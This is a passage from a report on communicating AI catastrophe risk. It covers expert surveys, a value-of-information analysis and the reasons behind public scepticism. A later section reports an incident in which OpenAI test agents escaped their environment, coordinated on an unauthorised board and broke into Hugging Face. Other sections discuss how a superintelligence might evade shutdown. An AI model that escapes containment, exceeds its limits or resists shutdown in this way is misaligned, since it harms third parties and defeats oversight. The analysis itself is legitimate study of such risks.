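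In a third study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 particular risks. The experts could revise their answers over three Delphi rounds from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, spreading 100 percentage points for each risk across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected over the next five years. Assuming companies and governments added no new safeguards, the panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. AI with dangerous capabilities came highest, at 21.5 per cent. Assuming practical and affordable safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent.

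These people specialised in AI risk, and some had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Results can depend heavily on who answers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50 per cent to nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023, when the median was 5 per cent.

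### Facts, dates and definitions

Some of this disagreement is about facts. *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI* (Bojić, 2025) compares interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Hinton and Bengio both speak of an existential threat, and Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. LeCun argues that a machine would try to dominate people only if engineers built in the drive to do so, and that they can leave it out. In an influence diagram, this is a dispute about whether an arrow exists, and experiments could eventually settle it by showing whether such drives arise in capable systems without anyone intending them.

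Experts also disagree about timing. Portfolio reports that the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 when asked when machines could take over every occupation. The two questions sound similar, and the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 22 per cent thought artificial general intelligence already existed and 4 per cent thought nobody could ever build it.

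The meaning of a probability also depends on the period it covers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some estimates by people who work on AI. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates don't show which of the three is most worried, because they cover different periods and conditions. A 10 per cent risk over five years would, if it stayed constant, reach 88 per cent over a century (1 − 0.9²⁰), so a person who says "10 per cent in five years" is far more alarmed than one who says "10 per cent, ever".

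Experts' estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In the Delphi study it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of a collapse of democracy. An expert who expects a very expensive cyberattack but thinks extinction is wildly implausible could therefore give Saeri and colleagues a high number and AI Impacts a number near zero. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. A $100 billion loss would not meet this report's definition of AI catastrophe either, so the panel's figures are weaker evidence about extinction than a headline might suggest.

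Stating a threshold clears up much, but not all, of the confusion over definitions. Saeri and colleagues distinguish empirical disagreements, which better evidence could settle, from normative ones, which it could not. They apply this distinction to disagreements about who is vulnerable to AI and who is responsible for it, but it applies to catastrophe too. Two experts could agree that people will live in comfort while machines make every important decision, but disagree about whether that would be a disaster.

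A team can remove avoidable disagreements by telling all its specialists which outcome, period and policies to assume, then asking about one arrow on the chart at a time. Asking "If a capable system had a goal its makers didn't intend, could people still shut it down?" helps the team find where specialists disagree, while asking "What is your P(doom)?" lumps every dispute together. Some disagreement will remain. After three rounds, the members of the Delphi panel still differed sharply over the probability of the worst outcomes.

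### Four ways to build the expert model

Field asked his respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One said it was the belief that AIs "can be turned off if they behave badly". Another said it was the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans. A coder who treated either answer as the expert view would mark the other respondent wrong, along with a large part of the public. The team can avoid this in four ways, and would treat the common interview remark "They'd just pull the plug" differently under each.

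| Expert model | How a coder records "They'd just pull the plug" | What counts as a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled diagram, with disputed links marked | As a position on a disputed link | A belief that contradicts an undisputed link |
| Two or more rival diagrams | As a match with the "tool" diagram and a mismatch with the "agent" one | A belief that is wrong on every diagram |
| A common core only | As outside the core, neither right nor wrong | A belief that contradicts what nearly all specialists accept |
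| The dispute itself | As one side's view, with a note on whether the speaker knows that experts disagree | A false belief about what experts think, or why |

The pooled diagram changes the usual method least. Coders work with one diagram, and interviewers can see which links deserve more follow-up questions. The team should mark a disputed link with the opposing positions rather than an average. An average of 21.5 per cent could come from a panel in which everyone said about 20 per cent, or from one in which nobody did, because a fifth were nearly certain of catastrophe and the rest nearly certain there would be none.

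Before the interviews, the team also needs to set a rule for when a link counts as disputed. If a single dissenter were enough, hardly any belief about AI could be a misconception. If the rule were one specialist in five, the link about people always being able to turn AI off would be disputed, because 35 per cent of Field's respondents thought they could, but the statement that safety work often wastes time would not qualify, because only 17 per cent agreed with it. One in five is arbitrary, but readers can see the rule and object to it.

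Rival diagrams suit disagreements that affect the whole diagram, such as whether future AI will have goals. Coders then score every transcript against each diagram. A woman who talks about hospitals being slow to adopt software, banks fearing lawsuits and engineers shutting systems down might mention 60 per cent of the factors in the "tool" diagram and 15 per cent of those in the "agent" diagram. A team with only the "agent" diagram would conclude that she knew very little. The extra coding takes time, and the team has to decide how many rival diagrams to include. Field found two camps partly because several of his nine statements were about controlling AI. One of his respondents thought the real danger was the slow accumulation of harm to society, and neither camp's diagram would cover much of that.

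A common core gives the most secure corrections. Another of Field's respondents said the top misconception was the film plot in which AI becomes conscious and tries to eliminate humans. Neither camp relies on that story, so a writer could correct it without taking a side. The core can also cover who should act. The Delphi panel gave most of the responsibility for nearly every risk to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators, and respondents in Li and colleagues' survey of the American public named the same two groups most often. But a core leaves out the links that people disagree about. A leaflet that never mentions whether a system might resist being switched off could lead readers to assume that nobody worries about it.

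A message can be about the dispute itself, explaining which questions divide specialists and what would settle them. O'Donovan and colleagues want the diversity of opinion among AI researchers to be more public, and this would be a direct way to do that. The misconceptions to correct would then be about experts, for example that all AI scientists expect extinction or that no serious ones do. But a reader could finish such a leaflet knowing who disagrees with whom and still have no idea how an AI might cause harm. It would suit someone who wants to follow the public debate better than someone who has to make a decision.

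### Which disputes does a message have to explain?

A reader with a choice to make doesn't need every dispute explained. To decide which ones to explain, a writer can estimate the *value of information*, which is how much better the reader's decision is likely to turn out if she learns something first. Jon Merz applied this test to the side effects of surgery. An invented example shows how it works.

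Suppose a policy would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, for instance from 10 per cent to 9. The catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, which could be lives, money or anything else the reader cares about. A concerned camp of experts puts the chance at 10 per cent, and a sceptical camp puts it at 0.5 per cent. The policy is worth 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 10 units to the concerned camp and 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.5 units to the sceptical camp. Each camp supports the policy if it costs less than it is worth to them. The last column assumes that the reader thinks each camp is equally likely to be right.

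| Cost of the policy | Net gain if the concerned camp is right | Net gain if the sceptical camp is right | Value of learning who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | −4.5 | 2.25 |
| 12 | −2 | −11.5 | 0 |

When the policy costs 2 units, the camps give opposite advice. The reader's expected gain from supporting it is half of 8 minus half of 1.5, or 3.25 units, so she should support it if she can't learn any more. If she could find out who was right before choosing, she would support it only when the concerned camp was right, gaining 8 units half the time and nothing otherwise, or 4 units on average. Finding out is therefore worth 4 − 3.25 = 0.75 units.

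When the policy costs 0.3 units, both camps advise supporting it, even though one thinks the danger is twenty times greater than the other does. Finding out which camp is right would not change the reader's choice, so the information is worth nothing to her, and a writer can leave the dispute out of the leaflet. The same is true at 12 units, where both camps advise against the policy. The dispute matters only when the policy costs between 0.5 and 10 units.

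A leaflet can change how likely she thinks each camp is to be right, but it can't tell her which one is, and sometimes the change doesn't affect what she should do. If the policy costs 2 units, she should support it as long as she gives the concerned camp at least a 16 per cent chance of being right. If the sceptics' arguments lowered her estimate from 50 to 30 per cent, she would have learned something about the debate but should still vote the same way. A writer could tell her that she needn't decide which camp is right, only whether the concerned camp has at least about a one-in-six chance of being right.

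The example assumes both camps agree that the policy cuts the risk by a tenth, but real sceptics may dispute this too. If the sceptical camp thinks the policy would achieve nothing, it will oppose it even at 0.3 units, and finding out who is right is worth 0.15 units instead of zero. The writer therefore has to ask each camp what the policy would do as well as how great the danger is.

The figure of 1,000 units is a value judgment that the reader has to make herself. If she puts the harm of the catastrophe at only 150 units, perhaps because she cares little about people not yet born, the policy is worth at most 1.5 units to her. She should then oppose it at a cost of 2 units, whichever camp is right. Her view of how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore determine whether she should support the policy, even if the experts' dispute about facts remains unresolved.

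For the Californian in the earlier example, a rule that companies must report serious incidents is probably like the cheap policy. It costs little, and someone who doubts that AI could ever take over may still want to know when it damages a hospital's computers. A leaflet about the rule could leave out the argument over extinction. The cap on AI systems doing AI research is probably more like the policy that costs 2 units. The two camps would advise her differently about it, so a leaflet on the cap has to explain why they disagree about self-improving systems.

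Of the four expert models, the pooled diagram with marked links seems best for the interviews, because the team doesn't yet know which beliefs will come up. When the team writes the message, it can identify the disputed links that could change the reader's choice, give the rival accounts of those, and use the common core for everything else.

### False balance

Setting rival models side by side may lead readers to think that experts are evenly split. For years, journalists gave this impression about climate change by pairing a climate scientist with someone who denied that people were causing the warming. With AI, both camps can object to equal treatment. A person alarmed about AI may say that a page on LeCun's views gives readers an excuse to do nothing. A sceptic may say that a danger which only 3 per cent of researchers named as their main worry doesn't deserve half a leaflet.

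Presenting both sides is false balance only when it misrepresents expert opinion or the evidence. Almost all climate scientists accept that people are causing global warming, and they have measurements to support it, so a leaflet can leave out the dissenters without misleading anyone. No one has comparable measurements of whether people could shut down an AI much more capable than today's. Field's respondents were divided on that question, and so are some of the most distinguished people in AI. A leaflet that left out either side would misrepresent the experts more than one that included both.

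This reply is weaker on how much space each side should get, because that depends on who counts as an expert. Most of Field's respondents hardly knew the main argument that AI systems would protect themselves, so one could discount their opinions on that point. But many people who study AI safety chose the subject because they already took the danger seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards assessments by people with a financial or political stake in the technology, a group that would include much of the staff of AI companies. No panel is free of these problems, but a writer can at least say who answered and what the question was: "In a 2025 survey of 111 people who work on or study machine learning, about a third thought we could always turn an AI off."

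Even with accurate numbers in the text, readers may remember two columns of equal width and conclude that opinion is evenly split. A team can check for this by asking people who have read the draft how many specialists out of 100 hold each view. If most say 50, the layout has misled them, and the writer should change it. The same test could compare this draft with one that presents a single model, to see whether rival accounts help readers choose or convince them that nobody knows anything. No one seems to have published such a test for AI.

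## Is public scepticism about AI catastrophe a mistake or a form of knowledge?

Even after a team has charted the experts' disagreements, it will interview many people who think the danger is imaginary, remote or less urgent than other problems. Some of their reasons may be errors that a leaflet could correct, but others may be sound, or may concern something the experts left off the chart.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI scientists and executives signed it. Later that year Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the statement to 1,101 American adults and asked whether they agreed and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) reports that 342 of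 them, nearly a third, disagreed. Coders sorted their explanations by theme, and one answer could count under several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | The sort of thing people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Other things matter more | 36% | Climate change will finish us off much sooner |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The risk is overblown |
| Not yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation |
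| People will stay in control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace it |
| AI isn't capable of harm | 5% | It has no emotions, so it has no reason to take over |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many films |

The 23.4 per cent who said that AI would not cause extinction were about 80 people, or 7 per cent of everyone who answered. They had signed up with Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and Rethink Priorities did not adjust the sample to match the population. The statement also named pandemics and nuclear war, which led many people to reply that AI wasn't as bad as either. Someone can believe that and still think AI is dangerous enough to need strict rules.

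Pollsters have since asked many more Americans about extinction, and the results depend heavily on the question. In an October 2025 YouGov poll described in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), 53 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of registered voters called extinction from AI likely in a poll that ended in June 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction in an October 2026 poll.

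None of these polls shows why the other respondents are less worried. The YouGov answers are also hard to interpret. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, so at least 24 per cent said both. Some of them may have been unsure and called each outcome likely. Others may think, reasonably, that a machine could escape control without being cleverer than us.

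No pollster seems to have asked people for their reasons again, so the 2023 answers remain the best record. The "not yet" group has probably changed the most, since several of its members reasoned from what AI could do at the time. One wrote that AI just took information and rewrote it.

### Ignorance, denial or experience

The mental-models approach assumes that the expert model is more accurate, so researchers who follow it will tend to see a sceptic's unusual belief as a gap in her knowledge. That interpretation works for radon, and it seems to fit some of the 2023 answers too. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about it, which fits the same interpretation but doesn't show whether the unfamiliarity or the lack of concern came first.

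Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, go further and treat low concern as a psychological defence. They define risk denial as a bias that stops people acknowledging AI's possible harms. They interviewed a convenience sample of 13 people for about half an hour each, and had them rate statements about AI before and after reading scenarios in which things went wrong, such as a huge cyberattack that disrupted everyday life. Participants often felt powerless and saw the rise of AI as inevitable. Meier and colleagues concluded that emotional distance and getting used to AI's risks contribute to passive acceptance.

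The researchers call their findings preliminary, as they should with only 13 interviews and no control group. The larger problem is that they set out to study only people who underestimate the risk, without first establishing how large it is. In the theory they borrow, playing down a risk by comparing it with a bigger one is a form of denial. By that standard, the 36 per cent of sceptics who said that other things matter more would all be in denial, although a person who fears nuclear war more than AI may be right.

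Feeling powerless isn't denial either. In Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everyone, and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. He may be wrong about how much influence he has, but he isn't refusing to see a danger.

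People on each side of the argument offer psychological explanations for the other side's view. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the reasoning of individual speakers step by step. One speaker argues that people are complacent because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Others attribute the fear of extinction to films and novels, or to men's anxiety about their status. All of these explanations could be correct whether or not AI is dangerous.

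The case for treating scepticism as knowledge owes most to the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto their hills, and the government banned the sale of sheep from the affected area. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks, but some farms stayed restricted for more than twenty years. The scientists had relied on what they knew of clay soils, which bind caesium, but plants kept absorbing it from the acid peat of the hills.

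The farmers didn't know the chemistry of peat, but they knew things the scientists needed. When researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that binds caesium, farmers told them that animals used to open hillsides would lose condition in pens and spoil the results. The researchers later abandoned the experiment. The farmers also remembered how secretive the authorities had been about a fire at the nearby Sellafield nuclear site in 1957. Wynne argued that their distrust came from experience of these institutions, not from a failure to understand radiation.

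This parallel supports some kinds of scepticism about AI better than others. The farmers had worked with those sheep on those hills for decades, and nobody has comparable experience of a machine much more capable than people. But many people know a lot about how employers adopt new software, how companies behave under pressure and how often promised revolutions don't happen. One respondent in 2023 recalled writing a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, and noted that humanity was still here. I therefore expect lay knowledge to be most useful on how organisations will use AI, and least useful on what a very capable system could do if it escaped control.

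### What the Kenyan shoppers added

The Kenyan poultry study shows how the mental-models approach can include something the experts left out. The farmers' refusal to use the disinfectant dip makes commercial sense on a chart that includes shoppers' fear of the chemical, though it looks like ignorance on one that runs only from the dip to the bacteria to the illness.

Kara Morgan and Fischhoff explain in *Issues in Science and Technology* that a team should respond to such a finding by adding the missing factor to the expert model and, if necessary, recruiting scientists who understand it. In Kenya that could mean someone who studies how people buy food, who might have predicted the problem because it also occurs elsewhere. In *Heterogeneous Risk Perceptions*, a study of poultry buyers in Finland, nearly 90 per cent said they would not choose chemically treated meat, and only 7 per cent would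 take it if it was cheaper.

The experts could add shoppers' fear to their chart without changing their minds about the disinfectant, because they had learned only how people behave, not whether the chemical does harm. Wynne's farmers had a deeper objection, since what they knew about sheep bore on whether the scientists' experiment could work at all. An interviewer who hears a fear should therefore ask both what the person would do because of it and what she has seen that caused it. A team studying AI could easily record "I don't trust these companies" as an obstacle to communication and forget that it may also be evidence about the companies.

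### Five kinds of sceptical reason

Sorting sceptical reasons by what would count for or against them avoids having to decide whether scepticism as a whole is ignorance or wisdom.

| Kind of reason | Example | What would test it | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | AI does only what people program it to do | Observation of existing systems | Correct it and explain why |
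| Open empirical question | People could always switch it off | Nothing yet, for a system more capable than people | Give the rival accounts |
| Different priorities | Climate change matters more | Facts about each danger settle part of it; the rest is a value judgment | Supply the facts and leave the ranking to her |
| Distrust of the speaker | They only say this to sell their product | The speaker's interests and record | Disclose both and offer other sources |
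| Omission by experts | Governments will use AI against their own people | Whether adding it changes what the chart predicts | Revise the chart |

A leaflet can correct only factual errors, and these seem to be a minority. The themes "people will stay in control" and "AI isn't capable of harm" together cover at most about 47 of the 342 sceptics, assuming no answer fell under both. Some of the 47 made a forecast rather than an error, saying that people could and would regulate AI. But the coders counted only what people chose to write, and many who gave another reason, or who agreed with the statement, may also believe that AI can't depart from its program. The 80 people who said that AI wouldn't cause extinction can't be classified without asking them why.

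A single reason can also combine several kinds. *Why They Disagree* includes the argument that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because a biological disaster would kill everything on Earth and leave no time for anything more meaningful to arise. Biologists would doubt the factual claim that a disease would kill everything, but they can't settle the value judgment that what comes after humanity matters. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the same statement that Rethink Priorities used, accepts that progress in AI may have made a rogue system more likely. It rejects the priority given to extinction on the grounds that other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent.

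Distrust is reasonable when a listener can't check the claim. A chief executive who warns that his product could end the world may be sincere, or he may be advertising how powerful it is. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) questions the motives of wealthy "long-termers", people who give great weight to the distant future, and argues that a dogmatic one would sacrifice the well-being of people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. But a bad motive doesn't make a warning false. A warning is harder to dismiss as self-serving when the speaker loses something by giving it, as the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 did, though he could be sincere and still mistaken.

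Distrust can also make people more worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A coder who records only "distrusts AI companies" will therefore group people who dismiss the warnings with people who think them too mild.

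There is some evidence that sceptics have noticed a real gap in the expert literature. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Few of them considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Many described AI in human terms, and some tied the danger to consciousness. One supposed that AI would acquire motives once it became aware of its own mortality. A member of the public who objects that AI has no feelings is wrong about the main argument for loss of control, which doesn't require feelings, but her objection is a good answer to some of the published papers.

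Bareis and colleagues searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, and much of the writing on AI danger appears elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, which focuses on companies and states, came out after that search. So the omission is clearer in the takeover accounts than in the field as a whole. The ten-node diagram of loss of control includes competition between companies but not who owns the systems or whom the owners answer to. A node for ownership and accountability would be worth adding if it changed a prediction, such as whether a company would obey an order to shut a system down.

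### What the Hugging Face break-in refuted

The belief that AI does only what people program it to do was open to some doubt in 2023, and an incident in July 2026 refuted it more plainly. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

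METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI programmed any of this. The incident also refutes the view, held by one or two respondents in 2023, that software can't do harm without a physical body.

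A sceptic could fairly reply that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so they were still doing as they were told. In an interview, the belief that an AI system works on the task people set sounds like the belief that it stays within the limits they set. The incident doesn't contradict the first belief, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to gain power. But the incident does show that a system may not stay within the limits people set.

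The break-in doesn't refute the belief that people could always switch AI off, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them. But it did so nine days after the attack began, which should trouble anyone who assumes that people would notice immediately. These agents were far less capable than the systems in the takeover scenarios, so the delay is weak evidence about those. People who worry about loss of control can say that a narrow goal led the agents to seek access they shouldn't have had, as their theory predicts, while people who doubt it can say that a company ran a badly secured test and then cleaned up after it. The break-in is compatible with both accounts and has no bearing on whether climate change matters more.

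### Switching it off, and the charge of distraction

The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three of these arguments that appear often in the press and find none of them a compelling reason to play down existential risk. Their paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026.

The checkpoints argument, as Swoboda and colleagues call it, is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI before it causes a catastrophe. They could decline to build it, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" (He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, chiefly through misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could copy itself to other computers, hack into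 whatever people had kept from it, and make shutting it down too damaging. They think acting before anyone builds one is more promising, but only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it.

Swoboda and colleagues' reply to the idea that people could just switch off a dangerous AI depends partly on their definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people's in virtually every field, including planning and persuasion. Such a system would probably find a way round the switch. But sceptics like Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence brings that much power, or that anyone would give such a system the access it needs. Whether people could just pull the plug on the systems they are likely to build is therefore an open question.

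They also discuss the argument that AI is dangerous only because of human failings such as carelessness and greed, so fixing those would make research on takeover unnecessary. They reply that if every bad decision counts as a human failing, the argument is true but doesn't help us decide what to fix. Finding out which failings matter might require studying the takeover scenarios.

The distraction argument is that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as biased software and invasions of privacy. This is a claim about cause and effect rather than a ranking of priorities, and Swoboda and colleagues look for evidence of it. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that at least as well as talk of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes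 and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

That evidence is now old. By late 2026 Newsom was promising quick action on emergency shutdown powers, so the check on politicians needs repeating. It would help if someone with no stake in the matter did this, because Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. The rebuttal also doesn't apply to most of the public sceptics. People who wrote that climate change is more pressing were ranking two dangers, which doesn't require believing that worry about one causes neglect of the other.

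### The same test for alarm

Lay people can also overestimate the danger. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity (Blaze Media, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). Warnings from Anthropic's current and former staff were in the news at the time, which may have raised the figure. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 13 per cent put the chance of extinction from AI at zero.

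A coder who marks an answer of zero risk as overconfident has to mark "almost certainly" as overconfident too, because nobody has evidence that could justify near-certainty in either direction. The median estimate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was 5 per cent. Some specialists do think disaster is nearly inevitable, so that belief is within the range of expert opinion, but it is far from the median.

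Alarmed people have the same five kinds of reasons. Someone who expects AI to become conscious and hate us, or who thinks the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to attack humanity, has made a factual error. Someone who thinks a capable system would resist being switched off has taken a position on an open question. Others may distrust the companies and conclude that their recklessness will lead to extinction. Recklessness makes accidents more likely, but that doesn't mean an accident would be unstoppable.

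Worried people can notice omissions too. In the October 2026 poll, 62 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. A team whose only chart ends in a takeover could not place that answer on it, and might record these people as confused about the hazard when they are describing a different one.

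People who agree about the danger can still give it different priority. In Jain's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 per cent of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. They may think it is far off, feel unable to affect it, or have ticked "likely" without meaning much by it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but very few want to stop AI altogether. Some of them think the country needs AI to compete with China, which is a reason to accept a risk rather than a mistake about its size.

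Coders who are worried about AI, or impatient with people who are, may find it hard to treat both sides alike. A team could guard against this by having someone remove each speaker's conclusion from the transcript before a second coder sorts the reasons. "Computers do what people tell them" would then get the same code whether the speaker concluded that there was nothing to fear or that terrible people would give the instructions.

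## Should communication about AI catastrophe inform decisions or raise concern?

Once a team has sorted people's reasons for alarm or doubt and drafted a message, it has to decide what counts as success. A message meant to inform succeeds when readers understand the danger better and make choices that suit their own aims, even if some end up less worried. A message meant to raise concern succeeds when more readers worry about AI catastrophe, rank it among the country's important problems and support action against it.

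The mental-models approach aims to inform people, which Fischhoff calls *nonpersuasive communication*. But most people who have tested messages about AI catastrophe wanted to raise concern.

### What each aim would measure

A team that wants to inform readers can measure three things. The first is understanding, which it can test with true-false questions and practical problems, as the radon researchers did. The second is whether readers are *calibrated*, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten statements and right about six of them is overconfident. Nobody can score a belief about human extinction this way, but a team can ask how sure readers are of statements about AI that it can check. The third is how far apart readers think the experts' estimates are.

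Measuring whether a choice fits the reader's aims takes more work, because the team has to ask what she values and believes as well as what she chose. In the earlier invented example, a reader should support the policy that cost 2 units only if she thinks the concerned experts have at least a 16 per cent chance of being right. If she thinks the chance is only 5 per cent and supports the policy anyway, her choice doesn't fit her own beliefs, whichever experts turn out to be right.

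Concern is easier to measure than whether communication has informed people's decisions. Researchers ask people to rate their worry, list the country's biggest problems or say whether they support a law, and sometimes offer them a real petition to sign. None of this needs an expert model, which helps when experts disagree.

Informing decisions and raising concern often lead to the same message. Someone who learns for the first time that AI agents broke into Hugging Face will know more and will probably worry more. But the aims conflict when accurate information makes people less worried, as it should for those who think extinction is almost certain because they have heard that all AI scientists expect it.

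### The case for informing

The National Research Council committee judged messages by whether they left people better informed. It knew that many organisations care more about whether people do what the organisation wants, but it chose not to advise them on achieving that. It worried that if it only made senders more credible and easier to understand, they would push their own viewpoints more effectively, and the overall quality of risk communication could get worse.

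The committee also wanted messages to state clearly the limits of knowledge and any disagreement among experts. It thought that suppressing relevant information was wrong and usually failed in the long run. Its example of lost trust was the Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1980s, when many observers came to believe that dismantling regulation was a main goal of the agency's leaders. The committee warned that an organisation can lose its credibility quickly and regains it only by being open and accurate for a long time.

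Fischhoff took the same position on climate change in his 2007 article *Nonpersuasive Communication About Matters of Greatest Urgency*. As the title suggests, he did not think urgency alone was a reason to switch to persuasion.

Campaigners can fairly say that this case is limited, because the committee addressed its advice to government agencies and large corporations, though it expected many of its points to apply to others. Even for agencies, it left open whether it is proper for a message to try to get people to act, because that depends on what the law and politics allow the agency to do. So a campaign group could accept the whole report and still campaign. An AI company that warns the public about its own products has less room to do so, since it is the kind of organisation the committee had in mind.

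### The case for raising concern

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that even a well-informed public won't get safer AI if it considers other problems more important. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. They draw on research finding that politicians tend to respond to the public on issues of high *salience*, meaning those that people rank high among the problems facing them. Officials and organised interests mostly decide the rest. Polls find that people rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment, so they want to raise its salience, as the 1983 television film *The Day After* did for nuclear war.

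They do not recommend doing this by talking about extinction. They expect people to push away reminders of death, underestimate how fast a process grows when each step speeds up the next, and lose interest in dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they infer this from other subjects and that nobody has tested it directly on AI. The theory behind the claim about death also has problems, since Many Labs 4, a replication project involving about twenty laboratories, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings.

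Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would move people. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Using *maximum difference scaling*, they showed each person four randomly chosen messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in all.

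Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Inequality, mental health and existential risk were the weaker themes, with existential risk last overall. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The technique forces people to make trade-offs, so it ranks messages well. But a ranking can't show whether any of the messages works, since one of the 18 would come first even if none would persuade people to call a politician. There was also no control group that read nothing. People judged which messages were compelling, which may not predict what they do. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people worried a lot about jobs but rarely connected the worry to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

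Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. A single message about a chatbot therapist pulled the mental-health average from about zero to below zero. AI catastrophe as defined here includes weapons of mass destruction, under misuse. The test is therefore decent evidence that abstract messages about extinction appeal to few Americans, and weaker evidence that the same is true of messages about AI catastrophe in general.

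### What other experiments counted as success

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a larger test in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder who favours mobilising the public, describes the test. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Since the top harm scored exactly 100, the scores are probably relative to one another, not percentages of people willing to act.

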